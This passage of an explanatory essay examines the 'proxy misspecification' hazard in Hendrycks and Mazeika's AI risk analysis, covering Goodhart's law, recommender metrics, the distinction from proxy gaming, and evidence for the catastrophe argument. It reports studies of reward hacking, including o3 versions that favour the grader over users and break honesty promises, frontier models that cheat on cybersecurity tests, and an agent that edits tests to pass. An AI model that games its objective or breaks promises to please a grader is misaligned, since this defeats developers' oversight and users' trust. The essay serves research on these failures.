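# Proxy misspecification in Dan Hendrycks's account of AI risk

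## What Hendrycks and Mazeika meant by proxy misspecification

Proxy misspecification is the danger that an AI system will pursue a goal that only roughly matches what people value, and pursue it so well that the mismatch does harm. Machine learning researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika list it among eight speculative hazards from advanced AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). The idea is older than AI and also applies to institutions such as universities.

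A university wants its students to learn, but learning is hard to measure, so it looks at grades instead. The grade average is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something people value but cannot measure directly. A student who sets out to raise that average has made it an *objective*. For an AI system, an objective is the quantity or goal that its developers train it or tell it to pursue. The student is now an *optimizer*, meaning any process that searches for options that score high on an objective. The search turns up some good options, like studying more, but also easy courses. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda that Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, gives this example, along with that of academics who chase citation metrics at the expense of research impact.

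The general observation is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Grades track learning tolerably well while few people aim at them, and the aiming is what weakens the link. (This is an adage and no theorem. It gives no rate at which a proxy decays, and plenty of grade averages remain informative.)

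### A hazard in the engineer's sense

Much AI safety research aims to reduce existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks, then at UC Berkeley, and Mazeika, at the University of Illinois, criticized their own field for relying on "inchoate hazard analysis". Engineers who run chemical plants and other dangerous systems have had a working vocabulary for analyzing hazards for decades. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper applies that vocabulary to AI so that researchers can say which part of a risk their work reduces.

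In that vocabulary, a *hazard* is a source of danger with the potential to harm, such as the toxic chemical in the tank, and a *failure mode* is a particular way a system might fail, such as a valve sticking open. Hendrycks and Mazeika present their eight items as "speculative hazards and failure modes" without saying which are which, but their definitions mostly settle how to classify proxy misspecification. A flawed objective is a hazard because, like the chemical, it is present before anything goes wrong, and the failure is what the system then does with that objective.

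They break down the risk from any one hazard with a notional equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and common the hazard is. The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, not that anyone should put in numbers. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of a car crash, where driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability.

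Hendrycks and Mazeika also match each factor in the risk equation to a branch of AI safety research, which helps in applying the equation to a misspecified proxy. For a video recommender trained to maximize watch time, the hazard is the gap between watch time and what viewers value, together with the number of systems that use such a metric. Exposure is how many people the recommender reaches and how long it runs before anybody notices the problem. Vulnerability can be read in two ways. By the general definition, it would be the viewers' susceptibility to harm. But Hendrycks and Mazeika assign robustness research to this factor, and when they apply robustness to proxies, they are concerned with scoring errors that a powerful optimizer could find and exploit. Both readings are useful, and they call for different fixes.

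A longer version of the equation divides the whole product by "ability to cope". If people lose control of a strong AI system (Hendrycks and Mazeika's term for very capable future AI), their ability to cope may be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika take the equation to show that the risk is then unlimited. They get this result by dividing by zero in a formula they had just called notional. It vividly expresses the idea that nobody recovers from a permanent loss of control, but it is not evidence that the loss will happen.

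The eight items are:

1. *Weaponization*: malicious actors turn AI to highly destructive ends.
2. *Enfeeblement*: people delegate so much to machines that they lose their know-how and come to depend on them completely.
3. *Eroded epistemics*: misinformation and highly persuasive AI make humanity less rational.
4. *Proxy misspecification*: strong AI systems over-optimize and game faulty objectives.
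5. *Value lock-in*: technology perpetuates one powerful group's values, or groups get stuck in a bad equilibrium they cannot escape.
6. *Emergent functionality*: models show unexpected abilities or goals as they grow more competent.
7. *Deception*: AI systems mislead people because doing so helps them reach their goals.
8. *Power-seeking behavior*: AI agents acquire power because power helps with a broad range of goals.

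### The argument in the appendix

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe proxy misspecification in one sentence in the body of the paper. They write that strong AI systems could over-optimize and game faulty objectives, and that systems aggressively pursuing those goals could create a world distinct from what humans value. A system over-optimizes a proxy when it keeps raising the score after higher scores stop meaning better outcomes, and it games a proxy when it scores well without achieving the goal the proxy stands for.

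Hendrycks and Mazeika outline their reasoning in the appendix. Objectives direct what AI agents do, but it could be hard to create one that is general enough to use everywhere and still captures human values. Goal-directed systems also need measurable objectives, so by default they may end up pursuing simplified proxies of human values. The outcome could be merely "suboptimal", or it could be catastrophic "if a sufficiently powerful AI successfully optimizes its flawed objective to an extreme degree".

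The word "successfully" distinguishes proxy misspecification from a malfunction such as a stuck valve. Every component does its job, and a more capable system makes the outcome worse. This report later considers whether the argument supports the step from "suboptimal" to "catastrophic."

The premise about measurability mostly still holds, even though people now give AI systems goals in ordinary sentences. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that developers were already using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to fit language models to user preferences. A reward is a numerical score, so even a system that takes requests in words has been shaped by a number.

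### Watch time and click rates

In the appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika cite recommender systems as evidence that flawed objectives are already in use. Watch time and click rates are easy to measure, but they say these metrics often trade off against values such as wellbeing. They add that well-intentioned objectives have unexpectedly led people deep into conspiracy theories.

YouTube's history, as vice president of engineering Cristos Goodrow described it in a 2021 post for the company, supports part of this. YouTube learned in 2011 that a click does not mean somebody watched the video. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for footage of a Wimbledon match but keeps finding videos of people in their bedrooms talking about it. YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time was also a flawed measure. Goodrow admits to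 staying up late with random videos when he could have been learning a language. So the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Not everyone fills in a survey on every video, so a machine learning model predicts the missing answers.

Each of YouTube's replacement metrics was probably closer to what viewers value, but was still a proxy. The latest is a model's prediction of how viewers would answer a survey about their feelings. This history supports the claim that organizations deploy flawed objectives, and the evidence comes from a company with little reason to exaggerate the flaw. It is also a mild case, because people noticed the mismatch and changed the metric. Sometimes a metric also improves along with the value it stands for. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style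 videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

The claim about wellbeing has weaker support. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite only one study for it, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2013), *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*. The researchers recruited 82 people around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and texted them five times a day for two weeks, asking how they felt and how much they had used Facebook since the last text. More use predicted a worse mood at the next text. The effect was modest. Going from no use to "a lot" predicted a mood about 8 points worse on a 100-point scale. Heavier users' life satisfaction also declined more over the two weeks. A bad mood did not predict more Facebook use. Loneliness did, but the result held when the researchers controlled for it. However, the researchers did not assign participants to use Facebook more or less, and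 they call for experiments that would. They also did not record watch time or clicks, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a company *optimizes* those metrics.

Country-level data give little sign of a large effect. In *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, the average share of people aged 13 to 34 using Facebook daily rose from 4% in 2008 to 70% in 2019, while life satisfaction stayed fairly stable and both positive and negative experiences rose slightly. Averages like these can hide harm to some users more easily than a large harm to most users.

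Hendrycks and Mazeika give no source for the charge about rabbit holes, and Goodrow disputes it. He refers to recent papers that found YouTube's recommendations were not steering viewers toward extreme content. He is an interested party, and the papers may not settle what the earlier system did, because they studied recommendations after YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019. YouTube reports that US watch time on such videos from recommendations (outside viewers' subscriptions) fell by 70% after that change.

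Proxy misspecification requires only that a metric can rise while the thing people care about does not, and Goodrow's late nights are enough to show that this can happen.

### Telling it apart from its neighbors

Several of the eight hazards can lead to a powerful AI doing something people hate, but they differ in where the fault lies.

Value lock-in can occur without proxy misspecification, at least from the point of view of those whose values are locked in. Suppose a ruling party writes out its doctrine without error and a strong AI permanently enforces exactly that doctrine. The party sees no misspecification, because the AI has the objective it wanted. Everyone else can object that the doctrine is not what *humans* value, which would make the objective faulty after all. YouTube's reliance on clicks, by contrast, was proxy misspecification without lock-in, since clicks were a poor proxy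 that the company could change and did. Hendrycks and Mazeika seem comfortable with some overlap between the two hazards, since they recommend research on moral decision-making as a protection against both.

Proxy misspecification can be distinguished from emergent functionality by checking whether correcting the written objective removes the problem. A system given the right objective may still divide a long task into subgoals, one of which then displaces that objective. Hendrycks and Mazeika call these subgoals "intrasystem goals" and compare them to a bureaucratic department that captures power and turns a company away from its original purpose. Rewriting the company's mission statement would not help, because the mission statement was fine. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had already distinguished the objective someone writes down from the one a system pursues in practice. Emergent functionality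 also covers unanticipated abilities, which can appear in a model whose objective has not changed.

(The paper's heading is "emergent functionality". "Emergent goals" is the wording of a later list by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, at least as *8 Examples of AI Risk* reproduces it. That list also has "proxy gaming" in place of proxy misspecification. The Center for AI Safety's *About AI Risk* page credits the 2022 paper as the origin of its list.)

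Power-seeking is about means, and the same means serve almost any objective. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful whether an AI's goal is to cure malaria or to maximize watch time. An AI with exactly the malaria objective its developers intended could still accumulate laboratories and resist limits on its budget, which would be power-seeking without an obvious error in the goal. A recommender with a bad metric and no way to act outside its ranking page has a misspecified goal but does not seek power.

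A decent objection to the malaria example is that people value staying in charge of their own affairs, so an objective that truly captured human values would have penalized the power grab. The objective in the example didn't, so it was missing something. That seems right for an objective meant to cover everything people care about. For a narrow task, the distinction is still useful because developers could limit the system's power instead of trying to write all of human values into a malaria project.

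### Which human values, and whose

Hendrycks and Mazeika don't define the "human values" against which a proxy is judged misspecified, and this gap affects both the ruling party and the malaria project examples. The appendix entry uses "human values" and "our actual values" as if they obviously meant the same thing.

Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika are wary of treating users' preferences about tasks as human values, since users mostly prefer smarter models, and fitting a model to those preferences can just make it more capable. They point instead to "timeless" values, including intrinsic goods such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship, autonomy, love and the exercise of reason. They also want models to represent duties, such as a parent's obligations to a child. They don't treat present-day moral opinion as the final standard, because they think humanity's moral development is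 probably incomplete and that moral catastrophes may be happening now without people recognizing them. Since no single moral theory has prevailed, they want AI models of human values to reflect that uncertainty.

Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss which values matter in some detail, but they are much vaguer about whose values matter. They come closest to addressing this with an automated "moral parliament", in which sub-agents inside an AI system would bring the ethical beliefs of several stakeholders to each decision, but they do not say who would choose the stakeholders.

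The omission affects even the recommender example. Goodrow says a viewer may report being very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend them. A metric that predicts five stars for such a video is misspecified if knowledge is one of the goods that count, but if the standard is what the viewer wants, the metric is accurate and YouTube is overriding it. YouTube settled the matter for itself by having human evaluators judge which videos are authoritative under its published guidelines.

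## How proxy misspecification differs from proxy gaming

The texts make more sense if proxy misspecification is a fault in an objective and proxy gaming is an optimizer exploiting that fault. The two terms are easy to confuse because the Center for AI Safety's later lists have "proxy gaming" in place of "proxy misspecification". A university that judges students by their grades has a misspecified objective even before any student games it by picking an easy course to raise an average.

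Hendrycks and Mazeika never state this distinction, so it has to be inferred from how they use the terms. They warn that AI systems could "game faulty objectives", which suggests that the objective is already faulty when the gaming begins. Their paper also includes sample x-risk sheets, which are questionnaires on how a piece of research affects existential risk from AI. The sample on adversarial training (a method that trains a model on inputs designed to fool it) lists both "proxy gaming" and "proxy misspecification" among the problems that the research addresses. The sample on a set of text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally lists only misspecification. This roughly fits the distinction, since teaching a model about morality changes what its objective contains, while adversarial training makes an objective harder to exploit.

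In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety calls proxy gaming a "well-documented failure mode". That description is also consistent with treating the flawed objective as the hazard.

None of this is conclusive. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention gaming in their one-sentence description of proxy misspecification, so they evidently thought of the fault and the behavior together. Their long list of hazards and failure modes for researchers to draw on when filling out a sheet includes proxy misspecification but not proxy gaming. They don't define the difference between the two, and they probably would have if they had cared a great deal about it.

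### Four videos

Suppose a recommender maximizes watch time, and somebody can also measure exactly how much each video raises or lowers a viewer's wellbeing.

| Video | Watch time | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | +4 |
| B | 30 minutes | +6 |
| C | 45 minutes | +2 |
| D | 90 minutes | −8 |

If the catalog holds only A and B, the recommender picks B. B is also better for the viewer, so anyone who checks will conclude that watch time works as a proxy. If C is added, the recommender switches to C, and the viewer still gains something, but less than from B. If D is also added, the recommender picks D, which leaves the viewer 14 points worse off than B would have.

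Nobody changed the objective along the way. It was "maximize minutes" from the start, and from the start it left out wellbeing. Only the range of options grew. A test on a narrow range can therefore make a flawed proxy look fine: watch time ranks A and B perfectly, yet across all four videos its correlation with wellbeing is about −0.96. (Four made-up pairs of numbers are no evidence about real videos. They only show that both things can be true of one metric.)

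A system can game a proxy without any intent to cheat, even though the word "gaming" suggests cheating. The recommender, for example, chooses D just by following its instructions. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth discusses conditions under which maximizing a proxy is harmful, and his examples of proxies are ordinary ones, such as test scores for education and step counts for health.

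The company could respond to D by changing the score, as YouTube did when it added viewers' ratings to watch time, or by keeping the score and deleting D. Deleting D stops the gaming but leaves the misspecification in place, so the problem will return when somebody uploads another bad 90-minute video.

Watch time seems fine as a proxy if the catalog will only ever contain A and B, because it ranks every available option correctly. The same reasoning applies to any system whose options are fixed, but much less to the AI systems that worry Hendrycks and Mazeika, because a more capable optimizer can usually find more options.

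### Patients, boats and rats

Hospitals in the United States have used software to identify patients who need extra care, and one widely used program measured need by healthcare costs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the program underestimated how sick Black patients were, because less money was spent on their care than on the care of equally sick white patients.

The proxy was plainly flawed, but it is hard to find any gaming. The software predicted costs, and nothing in it searched for patients or treatments that would raise a score. A perfect predictor of costs would have made the same mistake. The Center for AI Safety has used this case to illustrate proxy gaming, presumably because the software did well on its proxy and badly on the goal. But if that is enough to count as gaming, the term covers every use of a bad measure, and we would need another word for what the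 boat in the next example did.

An experiment with the boat-racing game CoastRunners involved both proxy misspecification and proxy gaming. The designers misspecified the proxy by rewarding the agent for points when they wanted it to race well. The agent gamed that proxy by circling around to collect points, and it got a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and colliding with other boats, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recount in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. A less capable agent that never discovered this strategy might have finished the race under the same flawed reward.

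In colonial Hanoi, officials who wanted fewer rats paid people for rat tails. People cut off the tails and left the rats alive, and over time the rat population grew. (*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* tells a similar story, introduced with "as the story goes", about a governor of Delhi who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.) Before the bounty, a severed tail was good evidence of a dead rat, because nobody had a reason to cut the tail off a live one. The rat catchers created an option that had hardly existed before, the live rat without a tail, whereas the video recommender could only choose from a catalog. But the proxy was misspecified from the first day of the bounty, because the officials were paying for tails rather than for fewer rats.

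A proxy can also fail when no one is optimizing for it. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) observes that maximization can expose faults in proxies and that "so too can future events". It asks, for example, how people should act if many of them come to spend most of their time chatting with compelling bots. Suppose a health agency measures companionship by the hours people spend in conversation each week, which was a decent measure in 2005. Once people start talking to chatbots for hours, the figure rises even though nobody set out to raise it, and the agency has to decide whether a bot is company. Better data on hours would not settle that question, because the agency had never needed to decide what it meant by companionship. Hendrycks and his co-authors call for philosophical analysis to correct "structural faults" of this kind.

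It is less clear whether gaming can occur without misspecification. Suppose developers tell a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent edits the tests. If the objective is what the developers meant, the objective was sound and the agent cheated. If the objective is the number of passes that the computer records, it was a flawed proxy for working code. The second description is probably more useful for an agent that learns from rewards, because the developers reward the recorded number.

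Other AI researchers use similar terms and commonly separate the fault from the behavior, whether or not Hendrycks and Mazeika had that distinction in mind. *Reward misspecification* is a fault in which the reward a system learns from does not match what its designers want. *Specification gaming* is behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective without producing the outcome its designers intended. *Reward hacking* is behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, and some researchers use the term for tampering with the reward signal itself.

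### How the names changed

The 2021 agenda has no heading for proxy misspecification, but its authors separate the fault from the behavior more clearly than Hendrycks did later. They divide the technical side of alignment (making AI systems pursue the right goals) into four problems:

- *Objectives can be difficult to specify.* Laws run to stacks of pages, and people still have to interpret their spirit. Happiness, good judgment and autonomy are hard to define, let alone measure.
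- *Objectives can be difficult to optimize.* Short-term and long-term wellbeing often pull in opposite directions, so a system with the right goal may still pursue it badly.
- *Proxies can be brittle.* This is where proxy gaming comes in. If one neural network scores outcomes and another has to maximize the score, the second has an incentive to find and exploit the first one's errors.
- *Proxies can lead to unintended consequences.* The person who sets the proxy and the system that optimizes it can end up somewhere that neither intended.

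Watch time and clicks appear under the difficulty of specifying objectives. The boat appears under brittleness.

Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]*, used the term "proxy misspecification" in an Effective Altruism Forum post dated June 10, 2022. The post covers many of the same research areas as the 2021 agenda but puts existential risk in the foreground. They explain that much of the agenda's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that subject. They use "proxy misspecification" when they discuss teaching models ethics and building AI systems that do moral philosophy, and "gameable proxy" when they discuss adversarial robustness. This is close to the 2021 division, with separate terms for a proxy that represents values badly and one that an optimizer can exploit.

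The 2022 paper shares much of its text with the forum post, sometimes in milder form. In the post, poorly specified objectives could "create an existential catastrophe", while in the paper they could lead AI systems to create "a future that we would strongly dislike".

The Center then changed the name from proxy misspecification to proxy gaming in its public lists. The proxy gaming entry in *8 Examples of AI Risk* still begins with flawed objectives, which may lead AI systems to find new ways to pursue their goals at the expense of individual and social values. The speculative hazards had reached the general press by April 15, 2023, when Business Insider published *An AI safety expert outlined a range of speculative doomsday scenarios*, which includes a chart of them from the Center.

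Later in 2023 the Center for AI Safety replaced the list of eight hazards with four categories: malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It announced the paper behind them, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in its *AI Safety Newsletter 11* and put a summary on its website. The table sorts the eight older hazards by where the summary covers the same subject matter.

| Hazard in the 2022 paper | Part of the four-part scheme | Where the subject appears |
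|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Malicious use; AI race | Engineered pandemics; autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare |
| Enfeeblement | AI race | Dependence on AI as businesses automate work |
| Eroded epistemics | Malicious use | Persuasive AIs |
| Proxy misspecification | Rogue AIs | Proxy gaming |
| Value lock-in | Malicious use | Concentration of power |
| Emergent functionality | Organizational risks; rogue AIs | Unexpected capabilities; goal drift |
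| Deception | Rogue AIs | Deception |
| Power-seeking behavior | Rogue AIs | Power-seeking |

Some of these placements are a matter of judgment, and the row for proxy misspecification is slightly oversimplified. Under organizational risks, the Center for AI Safety warns that simple bugs in a reward function could make an AI misbehave. It cites OpenAI researchers who accidentally modified a language model so that it produced "maximally bad output". A model that maximizes a faulty reward isn't exploiting a loophole. This may be the summary's purest example of a faulty objective, and the Center does not place it under proxy gaming.

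*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, keeps the newer name. Two of its sections are titled "Proxy Gaming", one under rogue AIs and one under robustness in a technical chapter. In 2021 the topic had been part of alignment, though robustness was among the suggested remedies. No chapter or section title in the book contains "misspecification", but the book still covers the subject in a later chapter on ethics, which discusses the challenge of giving AI systems objectives that reliably benefit society. That chapter is in a different part of the book because Hendrycks first asks how to make AI systems safe and then, supposing that works, how to direct them. A misspecified proxy is relevant to both questions.

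On its current page, the Center says that proxy gaming is hard to avoid because it is difficult to specify goals that include everything people care about. It therefore uses the older idea, misspecification, to explain the newer one, proxy gaming. YouTube's and Facebook's pursuit of engagement is now an example of proxy gaming, along with the boat race, whereas in 2021 watch time was an example of the difficulty of specifying a goal.

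### Naming the fault after the behavior

There are good reasons to prefer the newer name, "proxy gaming." Gaming is behavior that people can watch, such as a boat going in circles, unlike an omission in a reward function. A flawed objective may look harmless as long as a catalog contains only A and B. Researchers can also build tests for gaming. Finally, almost any proxy is misspecified because it leaves something out, and the term "gaming" identifies the cases where the omission has started to matter.

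The newer name, "proxy gaming," also shifts blame from the company to the AI system. The Center defines proxy gaming as AI systems exploiting measurable goals "to appear successful" while acting against people's intent. This implies that the recommender is deceptive, but the company chose watch time as its goal. "Rogue AIs" is an odd heading for a system that follows its owner's instructions and that the owner could switch off at any time. "Proxy gaming" also poorly describes cases like the hospital software, where the harm came from calculating the wrong quantity, without any deception.

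The suggested remedies have changed too. For proxy misspecification, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended making proxies harder to exploit, detecting when a system games them, and researching ethics so that proxies represent human values better. For rogue AIs, the Center suggests technical research on topics including robust oversight, honest models and the removal of hidden functions. In its answers to frequently asked questions, it discusses which values AI systems should have and recommends building systems that adapt as moral views change. The new name may not have caused these differences, since the Center wrote the page as a short summary for a general audience. Still, robust oversight alone would not fix the video recommender, because a system scored only on minutes will still recommend D even if it measures those minutes perfectly.

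## The argument that a flawed objective could end in catastrophe

Hendrycks and Mazeika make their case in a few sentences of their appendix, and they hedge most of them with "may" or "could". Without the hedges, the argument has four premises:

1. Goal-directed AI systems need measurable objectives, and they pursue the objectives they get.
2. Measurable objectives leave out things people value.
3. Stronger optimization widens the gap between a high score and a good outcome.
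4. A powerful enough optimizer of a flawed objective causes a catastrophe.

This version is stronger than theirs, which only needed each step to be possible. Possibility is fairly easy to show, but anyone deciding how much to worry also wants to know how likely each step is, and the evidence on that is patchier.

### Do AI systems pursue their objectives?

Developers who train a system by reward choose what to reward, but the trained system may not aim at the reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained system may have no notion of reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run right, and still ran right after they moved the coin.

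If Turner is correct, a system trained on watch time need not be a watch-time maximizer. (It could be something worse, of course.)

Maier, Maier and David (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They give three reasons why the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", their name for the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective, is false. A model of finite size cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, developers train it on only a sample of the world, and they stop before training has found the best solution available. Maier and colleagues consider the resulting error an added danger because it comes on top of any gap between the objective and what the developers wanted.

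But their assumption is false even when a system falls only slightly short of its objective. A recommender that finds 99% of the available watch time does not satisfy its objective, yet it is still what Hendrycks and Mazeika feared. The sampling problem matters more, because a system that has seen only part of the world can learn the wrong goal altogether, like the agent that ran right.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Hendrycks and their colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found signs of goals that nobody had written down. The larger the model, the better its choices fit a single consistent set of preferences. Some were preferences no developer would have asked for, such as valuing AI systems above some people. In the terms of the 2022 paper, this looks more like emergent functionality than proxy misspecification, since correcting the written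 objective would not obviously fix it.

The best evidence that models do pursue what developers train them on comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The paper tests whether reinforcement learning makes a model pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Researchers cannot determine this from ordinary behavior, because a model that serves the grader acts the same as one that serves the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

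So the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, put the two in conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts, according to which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They gave a second copy documents with the preferences swapped, and then set both copies the same tasks. For any given style, they calculated:

Gap = (how often the model uses the style when the grader wants it and users don't) − (how often it uses the style when users want it and the grader doesn't)

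A positive gap means that the model's output favors the grader's taste over the users'. The documents have to cover both the grader and the users, because a model given only the grader's taste could reasonably infer that users share it.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party every time on short Python tasks. They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

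The starkest result came from a test in which the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the model was given documents in which OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. Changing the grader's supposed taste shifted the earlier version's behavior by 16 percentage points and the later version's by 78.

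This is good evidence that training can produce a system that pursues what developers score it on, and that more training can strengthen that tendency. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from coding, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The models also lacked the safety training companies normally give their products. Turner's warning against assuming that a system wants its reward still seems right, but some systems evidently come close to wanting it.

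### Can a measurable objective include everything people value?

A language model trained on novels, advice columns and moral philosophy captures much more of what people value than a click count does. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett based an objection on this in a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*. Earlier writers on AI risk had expected it to be very hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 already gave sensible answers to most ordinary moral questions, so developers could use its judgments as such a function.

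The usual reply is that knowing what people value differs from acting on it. In the o3 experiment, for example, the model sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and then broke its promise anyway. But this reply only partly addresses Barnett's claim, which was about the objective. He granted that it might be hard to make an AI care about human values. If developers can measure an outcome by asking a language model about it, a measurable objective no longer has to be crude.

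That weakens the second premise but doesn't remove it. Neth distinguishes proxies that omit a feature people care about from proxies that include every feature but combine them too simply, for example by adding up two goods without accounting for how much each one matters. A language model could factor happiness, fairness and autonomy into every judgment and still weight them differently than the people it is judging for would. Those people also disagree with one another, and Maier and colleagues add that even one person's preferences are rarely consistent enough to write down as a single function. A model's judgments may also become unreliable when another system searches for their mistakes, which is a problem for the remedies.

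So the premise should probably read "leave out or misweigh". The change would matter little if misweighing were harmless.

### Does stronger optimization widen the gap?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this directly. They took four simulations (highway traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and wrote nine flawed rewards for them. They then trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored the results by a "true" reward that the agents never saw. They sorted the flaws into three types:

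- *Misweighting*: the proxy includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong.
- *Ontology*: the proxy uses a different concept from the one people care about, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- *Scope*: the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time.

| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Type | Did the true reward fall as agents grew? | Suddenly? |
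|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Counts health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
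| Riverraid | Penalizes jerky movement too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontology | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of the patient's costs | Ontology | Yes | No |

Five of the nine flaws did harm as agents grew, four of them abruptly. One example is the traffic agent that maximized average speed. Small agents steered their car from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Past a certain size, agents stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. The smaller agents' behavior would have given little warning of this change. The many cars on the highway then sped up, so the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp went nowhere and the average commute got longer.

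Misweighting did harm in only one of four cases, which is consistent with the hope that an objective with the right components is safer. But nine cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the "no" for jerky movement in Riverraid holds only for larger agents. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the same flawed reward, the true reward rose for a while and then fell. In the insulin case, the larger agents lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who cares more about the cost of insulin than the health risk.

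Penalizing shooting did no harm because better pilots survived longer, and surviving earned points. A flawed proxy and the real goal can rise together as long as the same skill improves both. But even a strong correlation between them does not guarantee that the agent won't exploit the difference. Pan and colleagues found that the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most of their settings, including some where the agent did so.

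Whether a proxy's errors eventually outweigh the benefit of optimizing it may depend on extreme cases. Suppose every candidate's score is its real value plus an error. Picking the highest scorers selects for both high value and large error, and the very highest scores will mostly reflect whichever of the two has more extreme values. Further optimization keeps helping if value has the more extreme tail, but becomes useless or harmful if error does. Maier and colleagues draw on mathematical results of this kind, proven for particular distributions. They call the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow along any dimension the proxy ignores. They also say that nobody can measure the tails in advance, which seems to be as much a reason to doubt this default as to fear it.

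Current language models game their tasks too. The UK government's AI Security Institute checked its cybersecurity tests for cheating, defined as shortcuts outside a task's scope or against its rules. Every model it checked attempted to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of 475 runs each, and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%.

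The OpenAI rates show no clear trend, but that is weak evidence against the third premise. Pan and colleagues changed the agent's power while keeping the reward fixed, whereas successive commercial models can also differ in their training. AISI, as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, attributes much of the behavior to training techniques and "not just raw capability".

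Results also depend on the choice of test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 12.6% at AISI, had the highest cheating rate that METR, another evaluator, had detected in any public model. Some models also recognize a test and act accordingly, as Højmark and colleagues observed when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt.

The figures show that proxy gaming is common in current systems and that developers have some influence over it, but they provide little evidence about proxies for human values. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut in a hacking exercise has gamed a stand-in for "complete this task within the rules". How often it does so doesn't measure what its idea of a good outcome leaves out.

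### From a widening gap to catastrophe

Three theoretical papers try to show when optimizing a flawed objective leads to something much worse than a car stuck on a ramp. Each uses its own standard of harm, and none of these standards requires human extinction.

Neth starts from a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, people value several features of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy ignores at least one of those features. Maximizing the proxy then drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible level, because if one were above its minimum, the optimizer could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources for something the proxy counts.

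Neth's example has two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). People value the total of the two, and any combination that satisfies 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 is possible. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if people started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they started with 2 of each.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had a condition for when such optimization turns harmful, but Neth finds it unsatisfactory, partly because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. He offers two replacements:

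- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome.
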